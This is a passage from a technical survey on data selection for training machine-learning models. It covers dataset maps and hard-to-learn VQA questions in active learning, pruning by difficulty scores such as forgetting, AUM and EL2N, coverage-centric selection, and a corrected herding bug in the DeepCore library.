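| 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 | Easy to learn |
| 0.10, 0.60, 0.30, 0.80, 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.24 | Ambiguous |
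| 0.02, 0.05, 0.03, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 | Hard to learn |

Swayamdipta and colleagues mapped four text datasets with the language model RoBERTa. Most examples were easy to learn, and many of the hard-to-learn ones had wrong labels. They then trained a simple detector to flag likely labelling errors from the model's confidence alone. When they checked its output by hand on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, 76% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 4% of the others.

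The BUTD map of VQA-2 looked different, with 25–30% of the questions in the hard-to-learn corner. Karamcheti and colleagues argued that labelling errors in VQA-2 are too rare to account for so many. They examined 100 random hard-to-learn questions from VQA-2 and GQA, and all of them belonged to a few recognisable groups:

- Some require the model to read text in the picture, such as "What is the first word on the black car?"
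- Some require outside knowledge, such as the meaning of a symbol on a blanket.
- Some are underspecified, such as "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf holds several objects.
- Some require several steps of reasoning, such as finding a vehicle on a road that the question identifies only by a box beside it.

The paper calls these unusual examples collective outliers, meaning that they differ from the rest of the data but resemble one another, whereas a mislabelled photograph is usually an isolated case. The paper does not report how many of the easily learned questions also involve reading text or outside knowledge, so its sample does not show that every such question is unlearnable.

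The researchers grouped the questions by confidence to see which ones the methods chose, and called questions with confidence below 0.25 "impossible". The active-learning methods chose many impossible questions in the early rounds and moved to easier ones only as the impossible ones ran out. Uncertainty methods choose them because the model remains unsure of the answer. Core-set selection chooses them because they lie far from the labelled questions, and the researchers suggest that it keeps choosing them because the model never learns a useful embedding for them.

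Random selection also picks these questions, but only in proportion to their share of the pool. A subset that faithfully represents VQA-2 would therefore contain 25–30% hard-to-learn questions. Choosing typical examples might not avoid them either, because similar hard-to-learn questions can form a dense cluster, and TypiClust would select the most typical one for labeling. The researchers did not test such a method.

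### Removing the outliers

If collective outliers are the cause, active learning should improve without them. The researchers tested this in four steps:

1. Train a model on the whole pool, with all its labels, and build the dataset map.
2. Multiply each question's confidence by its variability.
3. Remove the questions with the lowest products, amounting to 10%, 25% or 50% of the pool.
4. Run the selection methods again on what remains and compare them with random selection.

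With half the pool removed, active-learning methods needed as few as a third to a half as many labels as random selection to reach the same accuracy. The advantage was smaller with 25% removed and smaller again with 10%.

This supports the explanation, but the rule also removes questions that are not outliers. In the invented examples above, the product is 0.0006 for the hard-to-learn example, 0.03 for the easy one and 0.11 for the ambiguous one. An easy question has a low product because its variability is close to zero, so the rule starts to remove easy questions once most of the hard ones are gone. Outliers were only 25–30% of the data, so at least 40% of the questions in the removed half were not outliers. A perfect rule would have removed nearly all the outliers with the first 25% of the data, yet the advantage kept growing after that point. Some of the gain may therefore come from having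 fewer easy questions in the pool.

Unlearnable questions cannot be the whole reason for the failure, because the selection methods still did not reliably beat random selection on the two small datasets, which had far fewer hard-to-learn questions. The researchers found that the methods chose moderately hard questions there instead, and that this also hurt accuracy.

### Hard but learnable

Examples on which a model has low confidence can still be useful. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa on different thirds of WinoGrande, a set of common-sense puzzles in which the model chooses which of two names or nouns fills a gap in a sentence.

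| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Highest-confidence third | 69.4% |
| Random third | 73.3% |
| Third chosen by greedy k-center | 74.2% |
| Lowest-confidence third | 77.9% |
| Highest-variability third | 78.7% |
| All the data | 79.7% |

On WinoGrande, the hard examples beat a random third by more than four points. The dataset has few examples in the hard-to-learn corner, perhaps because its makers checked the labels carefully. Its lowest-confidence third must therefore include many puzzles that the model gets right at least some of the time. In VQA-2, the lowest-confidence third would consist mostly of questions that BUTD never learns.

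The model also needed easy examples alongside the ambiguous ones. When the researchers kept only the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande, the examples with the highest variability, accuracy fell to chance, although the model could still learn from a random subset of the same size. Replacing a tenth of the ambiguous examples with easy ones let the model learn again and outperform a model trained on the random subset.

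### Would a stronger model learn them?

A dataset map describes an example in relation to one model, and Swayamdipta and colleagues note that the same example can move to another region when the model changes. Karamcheti and colleagues drew their maps with BUTD, which took its image features from an object detector poorly suited to reading text and could answer only from a fixed list.

Current vision-language models can read text in images. In *Model-Aware Data Selection from In-and-Out Information Interplay*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one such model, Molmo2, on questions about documents. Its accuracy rose from 0% to 40.7% after training on 8,000 randomly chosen examples. The starting score may partly reflect unfamiliarity with the answer format, but the model could clearly learn to answer questions about written material.

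With underspecified questions, the difficulty is in the label. If a question asks what is on a shelf that holds a vase and a clock, and the dataset records only "vase", even a better model cannot know which object is marked correct. *AQuA* (2026), a dataset of ambiguous questions about images, treats listing the possible answers as the right response in some such cases, but a fixed list with one correct answer does not allow that. In *Seeing Isn't Resolving* (2026), newer models were good at detecting missing information in the wording but often missed cases in which several parts of the image fitted the instruction. In one category, two of the models detected only 32.8% and 39.7% of the ambiguous cases.

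*Human Uncertainty-Aware Data Selection and Automatic Labeling in Visual Question Answering* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) returned to VQA-2 with newer models, including Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA. Ten people had answered each question and said whether they were sure. Training on questions with low human confidence added little or reduced accuracy across the models. However, the researchers measured accuracy with their own score, which gives less credit for answers that the annotators were unsure of. The standard score showed only marginal differences, so the evidence that these questions do harm depends on the choice of measure.

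A different task provides direct evidence that the limit moves with model size. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, trained language models on pairs of responses to learn which one people prefer. They ranked the pairs from easy to hard and trained on different shares of the data, starting with the easiest. The best share was 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 81% for one with 14 billion. Flipping the labels of the hardest 40% did not help, which suggests that the hard pairs were not mainly mislabelled.

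A larger or better-trained model does not make every example learnable. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) studied reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, in which a model attempts each problem several times and training reinforces the attempts that reach the right answer. They defined hard problems as those the model initially solved less than 10% of the time. Among the hard problems with some correct attempts, about half stayed below 10% to the end of training. With the smallest model, 30.2% of the hard problems were never learned despite correct attempts, 25.6% were learned, and 23.5% had no correct attempt in at least one of three training runs.

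Adding more correct attempts did not fix this, nor did adding new problems that GPT-5 wrote to use the same strategy. Adding simpler subproblems that led to the solution did not help either, because the model learned the subproblems but still failed on the originals. The unlearnable problems required adjustments to the model that differed from those for other problems and from one another, so they were not collective outliers like the VQA-2 groups. In a model that had received further general training, the adjustments for hard problems were more similar to the rest. The researchers did not test whether that model then learned the hard problems, and all their models were small, with 3 billion parameters or fewer.

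### Selection with pretrained models

Better starting models have not made selection methods reliable. Huseljic, Herde and colleagues (2025), in *Cleaning the Pool*, tested active learning on six image datasets with three pretrained networks and found that no single method was best in every case. They improved the individual methods by filtering the pool first. In each of five rounds, every method repeatedly picks batches from random samples of the pool, and only images picked by at least one method stay. In VQA-2 the methods tended to pick the unlearnable questions, so the same filter would probably keep them.

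Mislabelled examples are easier to remove if the labels are already available. *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty* (2025) used the same two coordinates that a dataset map uses. The researchers gave 10,000 of CIFAR-100's 50,000 training images wrong labels, trained for 30 passes and discarded half the data. Only 116 of the mislabelled images remained, whereas a random half would contain about 5,000.

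Wang and colleagues developed a method for telling hard examples from useless ones when fine-tuning a language model. It compares the model's internal state as it processes the correct response with its state as it processes its own response. Differences in the early layers mostly reflect style and format, so the method uses only the part of the late-layer difference that the early layers do not predict. When the researchers added random junk to the data, a score based on the model's loss ranked the junk above every clean example, while their method ranked it below 99.7% of them.

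They also compared the selection methods on mathematics, programming and science, using four subset sizes for each, from 1,000 to 8,000 examples out of 80,000. K-center selection beat random selection in only three of the 12 comparisons, while their method beat it in nine. Their method needs the correct response to calculate its score, so it can be used to prune a labelled pool but not to choose which questions to send to annotators.

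## Keeping only the hardest images: the collapse at high pruning rates

When a pool is already labeled, researchers can train a network on all of it, measure how hard each example was to learn, and keep only the hardest ones. This method does not aim for diversity and may keep two nearly identical hard images. But hard examples tend to lie in sparse regions, away from the ordinary members of their class, so the subset consists largely of peripheral examples. The accuracy of a network trained on this subset shows how well a network can learn from peripheral examples with few ordinary ones.

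The usual argument for keeping only the hardest images is that an easy image resembles many others, so the network can do without it. The method works at moderate pruning rates. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier experiment in which networks trained on the hardest half of CIFAR-10 were as accurate as networks trained on all of it.

### Three ways to score difficulty

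The forgetting score counts how often the network classifies an image correctly after one pass through the data and wrongly after the next. A high score means a hard image.

The area under the margin (AUM) is an image's average margin over all training passes. The margin after each pass is the probability the model gives the correct class minus the highest probability it gives any other class. A low or negative AUM means the image is hard.

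EL2N measures the size of the network's error early in training. It is the length of the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others:

EL2N = √((1 − p)² + the sum of q² over all other classes)

where p is the probability of the correct class and q the probability of another class. The original version averages this over about ten networks, each trained for about ten passes. Moser and colleagues square the length in their survey, which gives the same ranking for a single network but can change it after averaging.

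The table shows three invented images, all labelled "cat", in a dataset with the classes cat, dog and ship.

| Image | Probabilities of cat, dog and ship after passes 1 to 4 | Forgetting score | AUM | EL2N after pass 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1; then 0.8, 0.1, 0.1; then 0.9, 0.1, 0 twice | 0 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| Blurred cat | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1; then 0.3, 0.6, 0.1; then 0.6, 0.3, 0.1; then 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 2 | −0.10 | 0.93 |
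| Dog with the wrong label | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1; then 0.1, 0.9, 0 three times | 0 | −0.73 | 1.27 |

AUM and EL2N rank the mislabelled dog as the hardest image, so a hardest-first rule would keep it before the blurred cat. The dog's forgetting score is zero because the network never classified it correctly and so could not forget it. Code that uses the forgetting score has to separately handle images the network never learned, or it will rank them with easy images like the clear cat.

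### Accuracy with 90% of the images removed

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates*, ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by each score, removed the easiest ones, and trained ResNet-18 networks on the rest. A network trained on all the images reached 95.23% accuracy.

| Share of images removed | 30% | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
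| Random selection | 94.33% | 93.40% | 90.94% | 87.98% | 79.04% |
| Forgetting score | 95.36% | 95.29% | 90.56% | 62.74% | 34.03% |
| AUM | 95.07% | 95.26% | 91.36% | 57.84% | 28.06% |
| EL2N | 95.44% | 94.61% | 87.48% | 70.32% | 22.33% |

With 30% or 50% of the images removed, all three scores beat random selection. With 90% removed, accuracy with the forgetting score was 45 points below random selection, and accuracy with EL2N was not far above the 10% expected from guessing. On CIFAR-100 with 90% removed, EL2N reached 8.36% and random selection 44.76%. Too little training cannot explain the collapse, because every network received 40,000 training steps, or about 2,000 passes over the smallest subsets.

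The size of the collapse depends on the setup. When Moser and colleagues tested SubZeroCore, selecting images by forgetting score gave 86.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 80% of the images removed, against 62.74% for Zheng and colleagues. One possible reason is that the SubZeroCore tests selected images class by class, so every class kept its share. On ImageNet, Sorscher and colleagues found that pruning by any of the difficulty scores they tried increased class imbalance, which reduced accuracy. Zheng and colleagues do not mention balancing the classes, so part of the collapse they measured may come from classes that lost most of their images.

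### Covering part of the data

Zheng and colleagues explain the collapse in terms of coverage. They measure the radius needed to cover a given share of the data, rather than the covering radius, which must cover all of it. A subset is a p-partial r-cover if balls of radius r around its examples contain a share p of the data, and r(p) is the smallest radius that covers that share. A subset covers the data better if its curve of r(p) against p is lower.

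Two curves may cross, so they compare the areas under them. In the pool of 100 points from the first section, the pair (0, 4) covers 98% of the points with radius 0, 99% with radius 6 and all of them with radius 20. The area is 0.01 × 6 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.26, which is also the pair's mean distance. The two always agree. The curve lists the distances from each example to its nearest chosen one, sorted from smallest to largest, and sorting a list does not change its average:

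area = the integral of r(p) from p = 0 to p = 1 = the average distance to the nearest chosen example

Zheng and colleagues estimated this average from the CIFAR-10 test images. They measured distance in the embedding of a network trained on the whole dataset and left out the test images that this network misclassified.

| Share of images removed | 30% | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
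| Random selection | 0.496 | 0.509 | 0.532 | 0.552 | 0.589 |
| Forgetting score | 0.492 | 0.511 | 0.551 | 0.580 | 0.631 |
| AUM | 0.496 | 0.518 | 0.558 | 0.586 | 0.646 |

At low pruning rates the three are almost equal, because even a hardest-first subset contains many easy images. At high rates it loses the easy images, so it no longer covers the dense regions where most of the test images lie.

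Mean distance cannot fully explain the differences in accuracy, though. The AUM subset with 80% of the images removed has almost the same mean distance as the random subset with 90% removed (0.586 and 0.589) and twice as many images, yet its accuracy is 57.84%, compared with 79.04% for the random subset.

Zheng and colleagues' theory for the measure extends Sener and Savarese's bound on the loss to partial covers, but the extended bound is wrong as stated. They prove that a single example has a low loss with probability p, then apply this to the average loss over the whole pool. If a subset covers 90% of the data and the model fails completely on the rest, the average loss is about 10% of the maximum, however small the radius is. Equilbey's later bound, which uses the mean distance directly, avoids this mistake.

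### When only the surprising labels remain

Pruning by difficulty also changes which labels the network sees. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (Ayed and Hayou, 2023) shows this with a task in which labels are partly random. Suppose 100 inputs lie on the left and 100 on the right. On the left, 90 have the label 0 and 10 have the label 1, and on the right the numbers are reversed. A good model predicts the common label on each side with 90% probability. Its squared error is 0.01 on an example with the common label and 0.81 on one with the rare label. Keeping the hardest 10% therefore leaves exactly the 20 examples with rare labels. A model trained on them learns to predict 1 on the left and 0 on the right, which is wrong 90% of the time.

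Ayed and Hayou saw the same reversal in a simulation. When they used a score equivalent to EL2N to keep 20% of the data, the corner of the plot where most labels had been 0 contained mostly 1s, and the opposite corner contained mostly 0s. More data did not help, because the rule removes the same kind of example from a pool of any size. They prove a general result for two-class problems. If a score depends on the label, and some inputs can have either label, then a sufficiently flexible model trained on a small enough share of the data selected by that score stays worse than one trained on a random subset, even when the pool is unlimited.

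CIFAR-10 labels are mostly certain, so the effect must be weaker there. But hard cat images often look like dogs, and a classifier trained only on such cat images may place the boundary between the two classes badly.

Their remedy fills part of the subset with a random draw from the rejected examples and gives them extra weight in training. If the rule keeps 20% of the pool and a tenth of that is random, the score selects 18% of the pool and the random draw adds 2% from the remaining 82%. Each random example then counts 0.82/0.02 = 41 times. This weighting makes the training loss correct on average, and in the simulation the model's error approached the best possible as the data grew. The remedy does not always beat random selection, and such large weights let a few examples strongly influence the result.

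### Coverage-centric selection

Zheng and colleagues' own remedy, coverage-centric selection, keeps the difficulty scores but changes how the budget is spent:

1. Train a network on the full dataset and give every image a difficulty score.
2. Discard a fixed share of the images, starting with the hardest. Many of these have wrong labels, and removing them leaves more of the budget for dense regions.
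3. Split the range of the remaining scores into 50 bands of equal width.
4. Divide the budget evenly among the bands. Starting with the band that has the fewest images, draw its share at random. If it has too few, take them all and divide what is left of the budget among the other bands.

Suppose that there are three bands, with 50 hard, 400 medium and 3,000 easy images, and a budget of 300.

| Rule | Hard images | Medium images | Easy images |
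|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest-first | 50 | 250 | 0 |
| Random, on average | 4 | 35 | 261 |
| Even across bands | 50 | 125 | 125 |

The even split keeps easy images in the subset but gives hard ones a larger share than a random draw would, so the subset is less representative than a random one.

With 90% of the images removed, coverage-centric selection based on AUM beat random selection on all five datasets that Zheng and colleagues tried.

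| Dataset | Random | AUM, hardest-first | Coverage-centric | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.04% | 28.06% | 86.08% | 7.04 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.76% | 8.77% | 55.03% | 10.27 points |
| SVHN | 89.58% | 52.58% | 92.27% | 2.69 points |
| CINIC-10 | 77.31% | 18.61% | 81.92% | 4.61 points |
| ImageNet | 52.34% | 9.93% | 57.36% | 5.02 points |

The ImageNet figures come from a single run of each method. Selection by forgetting score did not collapse there and reached 52.28%, almost the same as random selection. An image can be forgotten at most 45 times in 90 passes. Many of the 1.2 million images therefore had the same score, and the researchers broke these ties at random.

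To separate the two parts of the method, they tested each one alone on CIFAR-10, using the forgetting score.

| Share of images removed | 30% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 94.33% | 90.94% | 79.04% |
| Hardest-first | 95.36% | 90.56% | 34.03% |
| Even split across bands only | 95.23% | 90.78% | 59.35% |
| Removing hard images only | 91.50% | 85.62% | 80.62% |
| Both | 95.40% | 92.97% | 85.70% |

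An even split alone still performed much worse than random selection at 90% pruning, so the hardest images hurt accuracy even when easy ones are included. Removing only hard images, which at 90% apparently leaves the easiest tenth of the dataset, gave slightly higher accuracy than random selection at that rate and lower accuracy at the lower rates. The best share of hard images to discard rose with the pruning rate. On CIFAR-10, it was zero up to 50% pruning and 30% at 90%.

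The researchers found these shares by trying values in steps of 10 percentage points, which takes extra training runs. They do not mention setting images aside for this search, so tuning may account for some of the gain. With one band and nothing discarded, the method is the same as random selection, so a well-tuned version should never do worse.

Better coverage does not explain the lead over random selection. With 90% of CIFAR-10 removed, the coverage-centric subset had a mean distance of 0.592, slightly worse than the random subset's 0.589, but its accuracy was almost seven points higher. Coverage may explain why accuracy no longer collapsed, while the extra share of moderately hard images probably accounts for the lead over random selection. But favoring harder images can also hurt. When the researchers drew images at random with a higher probability for harder ones, accuracy was 77.66%,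 below that of uniform random selection.

The coverage-centric images also worked better for a larger network. A ResNet-50 trained on 10% of CIFAR-10 reached 85.65% accuracy with them and 35.21% with the hardest images, using scores from a ResNet-18 to choose the images.

### Moderate and D2 Pruning

Moderate, a method from 2023, avoids both extremes by choosing images whose distance from the centre of their class is close to the median. In Zheng and colleagues' tests its accuracy did not collapse, but it did little better than random selection. With 90% of the images removed, it reached 81.04% accuracy on CIFAR-10, two points ahead of random selection, and 52.16% on ImageNet, slightly behind. With 30% of CIFAR-10 removed, it was half a point behind random selection and further behind the methods that keep the hardest images, probably because it discards useful hard images along with the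 harmful ones.

*D2 Pruning* (Maharana, Yadav and Bansal, 2023) combines difficulty and density in one score. It links each image to its nearest neighbours in the embedding and gives each link a weight between 0 and 1 that falls with distance. An image's score is its own difficulty plus the difficulty of each neighbour multiplied by the weight of the link.

An easy image with difficulty 0.2, ten equally easy neighbours and link weights of 0.8 has a score of 0.2 + 10 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.8. A hard image with difficulty 1, ten equally hard but distant neighbours and link weights of 0.05 has a score of 1 + 10 × 0.05 × 1 = 1.5. The method selects the easy image first, then lowers its neighbours' scores in proportion to the link weights. A neighbour that also had a score of 1.8 falls to 1.8 − 0.8 × 1.8 = 0.36, so the method selects the hard image next. The subset therefore contains examples from both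 dense and sparse regions, with few near-duplicates.

Maharana and colleagues report better accuracy than earlier methods at pruning rates up to 70%, which is below the range where hardest-first selection fails most badly. They also found that greedy k-center picked too many easy images from CIFAR-10 at 90% pruning. This conflicts with Killamsetty and colleagues' finding that Disparity-Min, which selects images that are far apart, chose much harder images than Facility-Location did. The two studies measured difficulty differently, and Maharana and colleagues took their embedding from a network trained on the CIFAR-10 labels, which may place hard images closer to the rest of their class.

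### Easy examples for small pools, hard ones for large pools

Sorscher and colleagues studied when hard examples help, using a model simple enough to solve mathematically. A "teacher" has a list of N weights, T. It labels an input x, which is a list of N random numbers, by the sign of T·x, the sum of each weight multiplied by the matching number. A "student" has to learn the weights from labelled examples:

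1. Train a first student briefly on a pool of P examples.
2. Calculate each example's margin, which is the label (1 or −1) multiplied by the first student's output. A large margin means an easy example, far from the boundary on the correct side.
3. Keep a fraction f of the pool, either the easiest or the hardest examples.
4. Train a new student on these until it has fully learned them.

The best examples to keep depended on P/N, the number of pool examples per weight. When P/N was small, keeping the easiest examples gave the lower error, and keeping the hardest was worse than random selection. When P/N was large, keeping the hardest was much better. Sorscher and colleagues explain that easy examples show roughly where the boundary lies, and hard ones locate it more precisely.

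A simpler student shows why easy examples help at the start. Suppose that T has length 1 and the student just averages all its inputs, after flipping the sign of those labelled −1. The average points towards T by an amount m, the average margin of the examples. Random variation in the other directions adds noise of length about √(N/n), where n is the number of examples kept. The angle between the student and the teacher therefore satisfies

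cos(angle) = m / √(m² + N/n)

and the test error is the angle divided by 180°. With n = N, the errors are as follows.

| Examples kept | Average margin m | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest 10% of the pool | 2.06 | 14% |
| Random 10% | 0.80 | 29% |
| Hardest 10% | 0.06 | 48% |

The hardest examples lie so close to the boundary that their labels give almost no information about its overall direction. A student that didn't keep adjusting until it fit its examples would always do better with easy ones. The student in Sorscher and colleagues' model does keep adjusting, so once its direction is roughly right, it learns nothing new from easy examples, and only those near the boundary can correct it further. The best choice therefore switches from easy to hard examples as the training set grows, similar to the switch in the model of Hacohen and colleagues.

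The model also shows why hard examples can be useful. With random selection, the error falls in proportion to 1/n, so halving it takes twice as much data. If the pool grows and the rule keeps an ever smaller fraction of it, the error can fall exponentially with n. If the fraction is fixed, the error falls this fast only at first, then returns to the 1/n pattern.

All this assumes that the examples are ranked accurately. If the first student's weights are at an angle to the teacher's, the examples near the student's boundary may be far from the true boundary. At an angle of 10°, keeping less than 24% of a large pool brings no further improvement, and at 20° the limit is 46%. A subset of 10% would be below both limits.

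Sorscher and colleagues found the same switch when they trained a ResNet-18 on subsets of CIFAR-10 chosen by EL2N. On ImageNet they tested peripheral images more directly by clustering the images without labels and treating those far from the nearest cluster centre as hard. Removing the 20% of images closest to the centres did not reduce accuracy. The removed images were often near-duplicates, and the most distant ones looked like outliers.

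Accuracy did not collapse under hardest-first selection when the network had been pretrained on other data. A vision transformer pretrained on a large version of ImageNet and fine-tuned on the hardest 10% of CIFAR-10, as ranked by EL2N, could match one fine-tuned on the full dataset. The network had probably learned to recognize ordinary cats and lorries during pretraining, so it did not need easy examples in the subset.

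### Wrong labels and weak scoring models

A later paper, *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025), analyses a similar linear model in which the labels may come from an imperfect source. It proves that, with plentiful data and an accurate difficulty ranking, keeping the hardest examples is best if the labels are correct, and keeping the easiest is best if they are not. This is plausible because a labeller whose boundary is slightly off mislabels examples between its own boundary and the true one, so the wrong labels are concentrated among the hard examples.

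They also simulated pruning with small and large datasets and with good and poor labels. Keeping all the data gave the lowest error in every combination except a large dataset with good labels, where a small set of hard examples did better.

In one ImageNet experiment, a model was trained on part of the data, then used both to label images and to rank their difficulty. Keeping the easy images worked better when the model had learned from 160,000 images, and keeping the hard ones worked better when it had learned from 1.2 million. The model trained on more images also produced better labels, so the experiment does not show how much of the switch comes from the amount of data alone.

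Dohmatob and colleagues also apply the theory to language models. A model trained on 1,000 selected solutions to mathematics problems scored 56.7% on the AIME 2024 competition, while one trained on the full set of 59,000 solutions scored 53.3%. On the hardest AIME questions, however, accuracy rose from 28.4% with 1,000 examples to 64.9% with a million. They argue that the original model was already good at most of the questions but weak on the hardest, where it needed more data. They drew these figures from separate studies with different training data, and the theory explains them only in hindsight.

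The advice to keep easy examples when data is scarce has another difficulty in active learning, because the labels that train the scoring model come out of the labelling budget. *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning* (Cui and Lu, 2026) analyses a linear classifier that is trained on a random first batch and then used to choose the remaining examples to label. With a small pool, choosing easy examples was consistently worse than choosing hard ones, although it was better when the scoring model was perfect. The examples that a poor first model scores as easy are those that agree with its mistaken direction, so training on them strengthens the mistake. TypiClust avoids this problem because it judges typicality from density, without a trained classifier.

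Cui and Lu also found that the first batch has a best size. If it is too small, the scoring model selects poor examples, and if it is too large, little of the budget remains for the examples the model selects. They saw the same pattern with a classifier trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. In the linear model, for some budgets, mixing examples close to the boundary with examples far from it gave a lower error than using either kind alone.

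## Herding with its sign reversed: eleven methods run again in 2026

Subsets of the hardest images differ from random ones in several ways, including their labels, class proportions and distance from the class centres, so the collapse in accuracy has several possible causes. A programming error in DeepCore, a widely used code library for selection methods, led to a simpler comparison. The library's version of herding, a method meant to choose representative examples, took the farthest example at each step instead of the nearest. Liu and Han (2026), in *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, corrected the error and reran herding along with ten other methods.

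### How herding chooses

Herding adds examples one at a time so that the subset's average embedding stays close to the pool's. *Herding Dynamical Weights to Learn* (Welling, 2009) proposed it as a way to generate artificial samples that reproduce averages measured on real data, without first fitting a probability model. *iCaRL* (Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2016) later used it to choose the few images of old classes that a classifier can store as it learns new ones.

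Their rule works within one class. Write μ for the average embedding of the class and p₁, p₂ and so on for the embeddings of the images chosen so far. The k-th choice is the image x that minimises

the length of μ − (p₁ + … + pₖ₋₁ + x)/k

Multiplying by k does not change which image gives the smallest value, so the rule amounts to two steps:

1. Calculate the target t = kμ − (p₁ + … + pₖ₋₁), the embedding that would make the subset's average exactly μ.
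2. Choose the remaining image that is nearest to t.

*Super-Samples from Kernel Herding* (Chen, Welling and Smola, 2012) showed that under mild conditions the gap between the two averages shrinks as 1/k, where k is the number of chosen examples. With random examples it shrinks as 1/√k, so ten herded examples can match the average roughly as well as 100 random ones. The rule favours dense regions, but each choice moves the target away from the region it came from, which also gives the subset some diversity.

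Matching the average is a weak form of representativeness, though. Two images at opposite edges of a class can have the right average yet resemble few of its members. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by replacing the embedding with a similarity function equivalent to using infinitely many features, but the image versions, including DeepCore's, match the plain average.

### The farthest example instead of the nearest

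The public *DeepCore* code calculates the target correctly but then picks the image with the largest distance from it. Welling's original rule picks the image whose embedding has the largest inner product with the target, a measure of similarity. For embeddings of equal length, this is the nearest image. The error may have arisen when a programmer replaced inner products with distances but kept the maximum, which reverses the rule.

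The pool of 100 points from the first section shows the effect. It has 49 points at 0, 49 at 4, and outliers at −20 and 10, so its average is 1.86. For simplicity, both rules here choose from the whole pool without using the classes.

| Choice | Target, correct rule | Point chosen | Target, reversed rule | Point chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.86 | 0 | 1.86 | −20 |
| 2 | 3.72 | 4 | 23.72 | 0 |
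| 3 | 1.58 | 0 | 25.58 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.44 | 4 | 27.44 | 0 |

The correct rule alternates between the two dense groups, and a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on its choices labels every point correctly. The reversed rule first picks the outlier at −20. That moves the target far to the right, and the farthest remaining point is again on the left, so the next three choices all come from the group at 0. The subset contains only class A, so accuracy is 50%.

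Something similar should happen with real embeddings. Each off-centre choice pushes the target further to the opposite side. Once the target is far away, the image farthest from it is the one furthest in the direction of the earlier choices. The reversed rule therefore starts with the outermost images on one side of a class and works inwards. Such a subset is atypical but not diverse, because its images lie on the same side.

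*DeepCore* (Guo, Zhao and Bai, 2022), the paper that introduced the library, describes herding correctly in its text, but its results for herding are poor. They come from ResNet-18 networks trained on subsets with the same number of images from each class.

| Share of the data kept | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, herding | ImageNet, random | ImageNet, herding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36.7% | 34.8% | 8.85% | 4.17% |
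| 10% | 75.7% | 63.5% | 52.10% | 28.06% |
| 30% | 90.2% | 80.1% | 64.11% | 48.58% |

Guo and colleagues attributed this to the embedding. Herding assumes a fixed representation of the data, and theirs came from a network trained for only ten passes, so they suggested that a fully trained network might give better results. Their explanation was reasonable, but the reversed rule now seems a much more likely cause of the ImageNet figures.

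Liu and Han changed only the selection rule, and herding's accuracy with 10% of CIFAR-10 rose from 66.36% to 72.24%, averaged over three runs. They say at one point that the farthest example is the right choice, but they state the rule correctly in their list of corrections.

The correction is an accidental experiment, because the two versions share the same embedding, budget, class proportions and training settings. It shows that moving a subset away from the centre of each class can lower accuracy by about six points. It does not show whether representative subsets are better than diverse ones, since the reversed rule does not produce diverse subsets. The comparison also covers only one dataset and one subset size, and Liu and Han did not measure how far apart the images in each version were.

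The correction also does not show that herding beats random selection. In a separate batch of runs with the same training settings, a random 10% of CIFAR-10 reached 72.76%, about the same as the corrected method. The six points are the accuracy lost by training on a lopsided subset, and random selection avoids that loss too.

Evidence from classifiers that learn new classes over time is also mixed. *Revisiting Distillation and Incremental Classifier Learning* (2018) reports no significant difference between herding and random choice in iCaRL. The embedding changes whenever the classifier learns new classes, so images that matched a class average earlier may no longer do so. In *Uniform Herding*, Subedi (2026) repeated the herding after each group of new classes, using the current embedding and a larger store of candidate images. On CIFAR-100, this gave 44.00% accuracy, compared with 41.61%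 when random selection replaced herding. Subedi cautions that three seeds are too few to estimate such a small difference reliably. The classifier also assigned each image to the class with the nearest average, a rule that suits subsets chosen to match averages.

Liu and Han fixed eight other errors in the library. Six only made the code crash, but two changed accuracy. One misplaced a weight in the Graph Cut function, and the other discarded the weights that the Craig and GradMatch methods give to their chosen examples. Published comparisons that relied on the library may therefore need checking. For example, when Moser and colleagues tested SubZeroCore with DeepCore, ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 subsets of the same size reached 73.1% accuracy with herding and 86.6% with k-center greedy. The reversed rule may account for some of that gap.

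### Eleven methods with the same training settings

With the corrected code, Liu and Han compared 11 methods on CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet, ImageNet and CUB-200, which has about 6,000 photographs of 200 bird species. They kept between 5% and 70% of each dataset. They released the results of 1,674 runs, including the training-time experiments described below. On each dataset, every method used the same ResNet-18 network and training settings. All the methods except plain random selection took an equal share of each class. Craig, GradMatch and Graph Cut were too slow to run on ImageNet.

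The table gives average ranks on Tiny ImageNet for some of the methods, where 1 is the best of the 11. For the last column, Liu and Han used a small vision transformer, a different type of network, instead of ResNet-18 and trained it from scratch for 300 passes.

| Method | ResNet-18, 200 passes | ResNet-18, 50 passes | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herding | 1.56 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| Forgetting score | 2.56 | 1.83 | 1.00 |
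| Random, balanced by class | 3.44 | 4.67 | 5.50 |
| Random | 3.56 | 4.33 | 4.61 |
| K-center greedy | 7.11 | 7.11 | 10.06 |
| EL2N | 9.67 | 9.67 | 10.89 |

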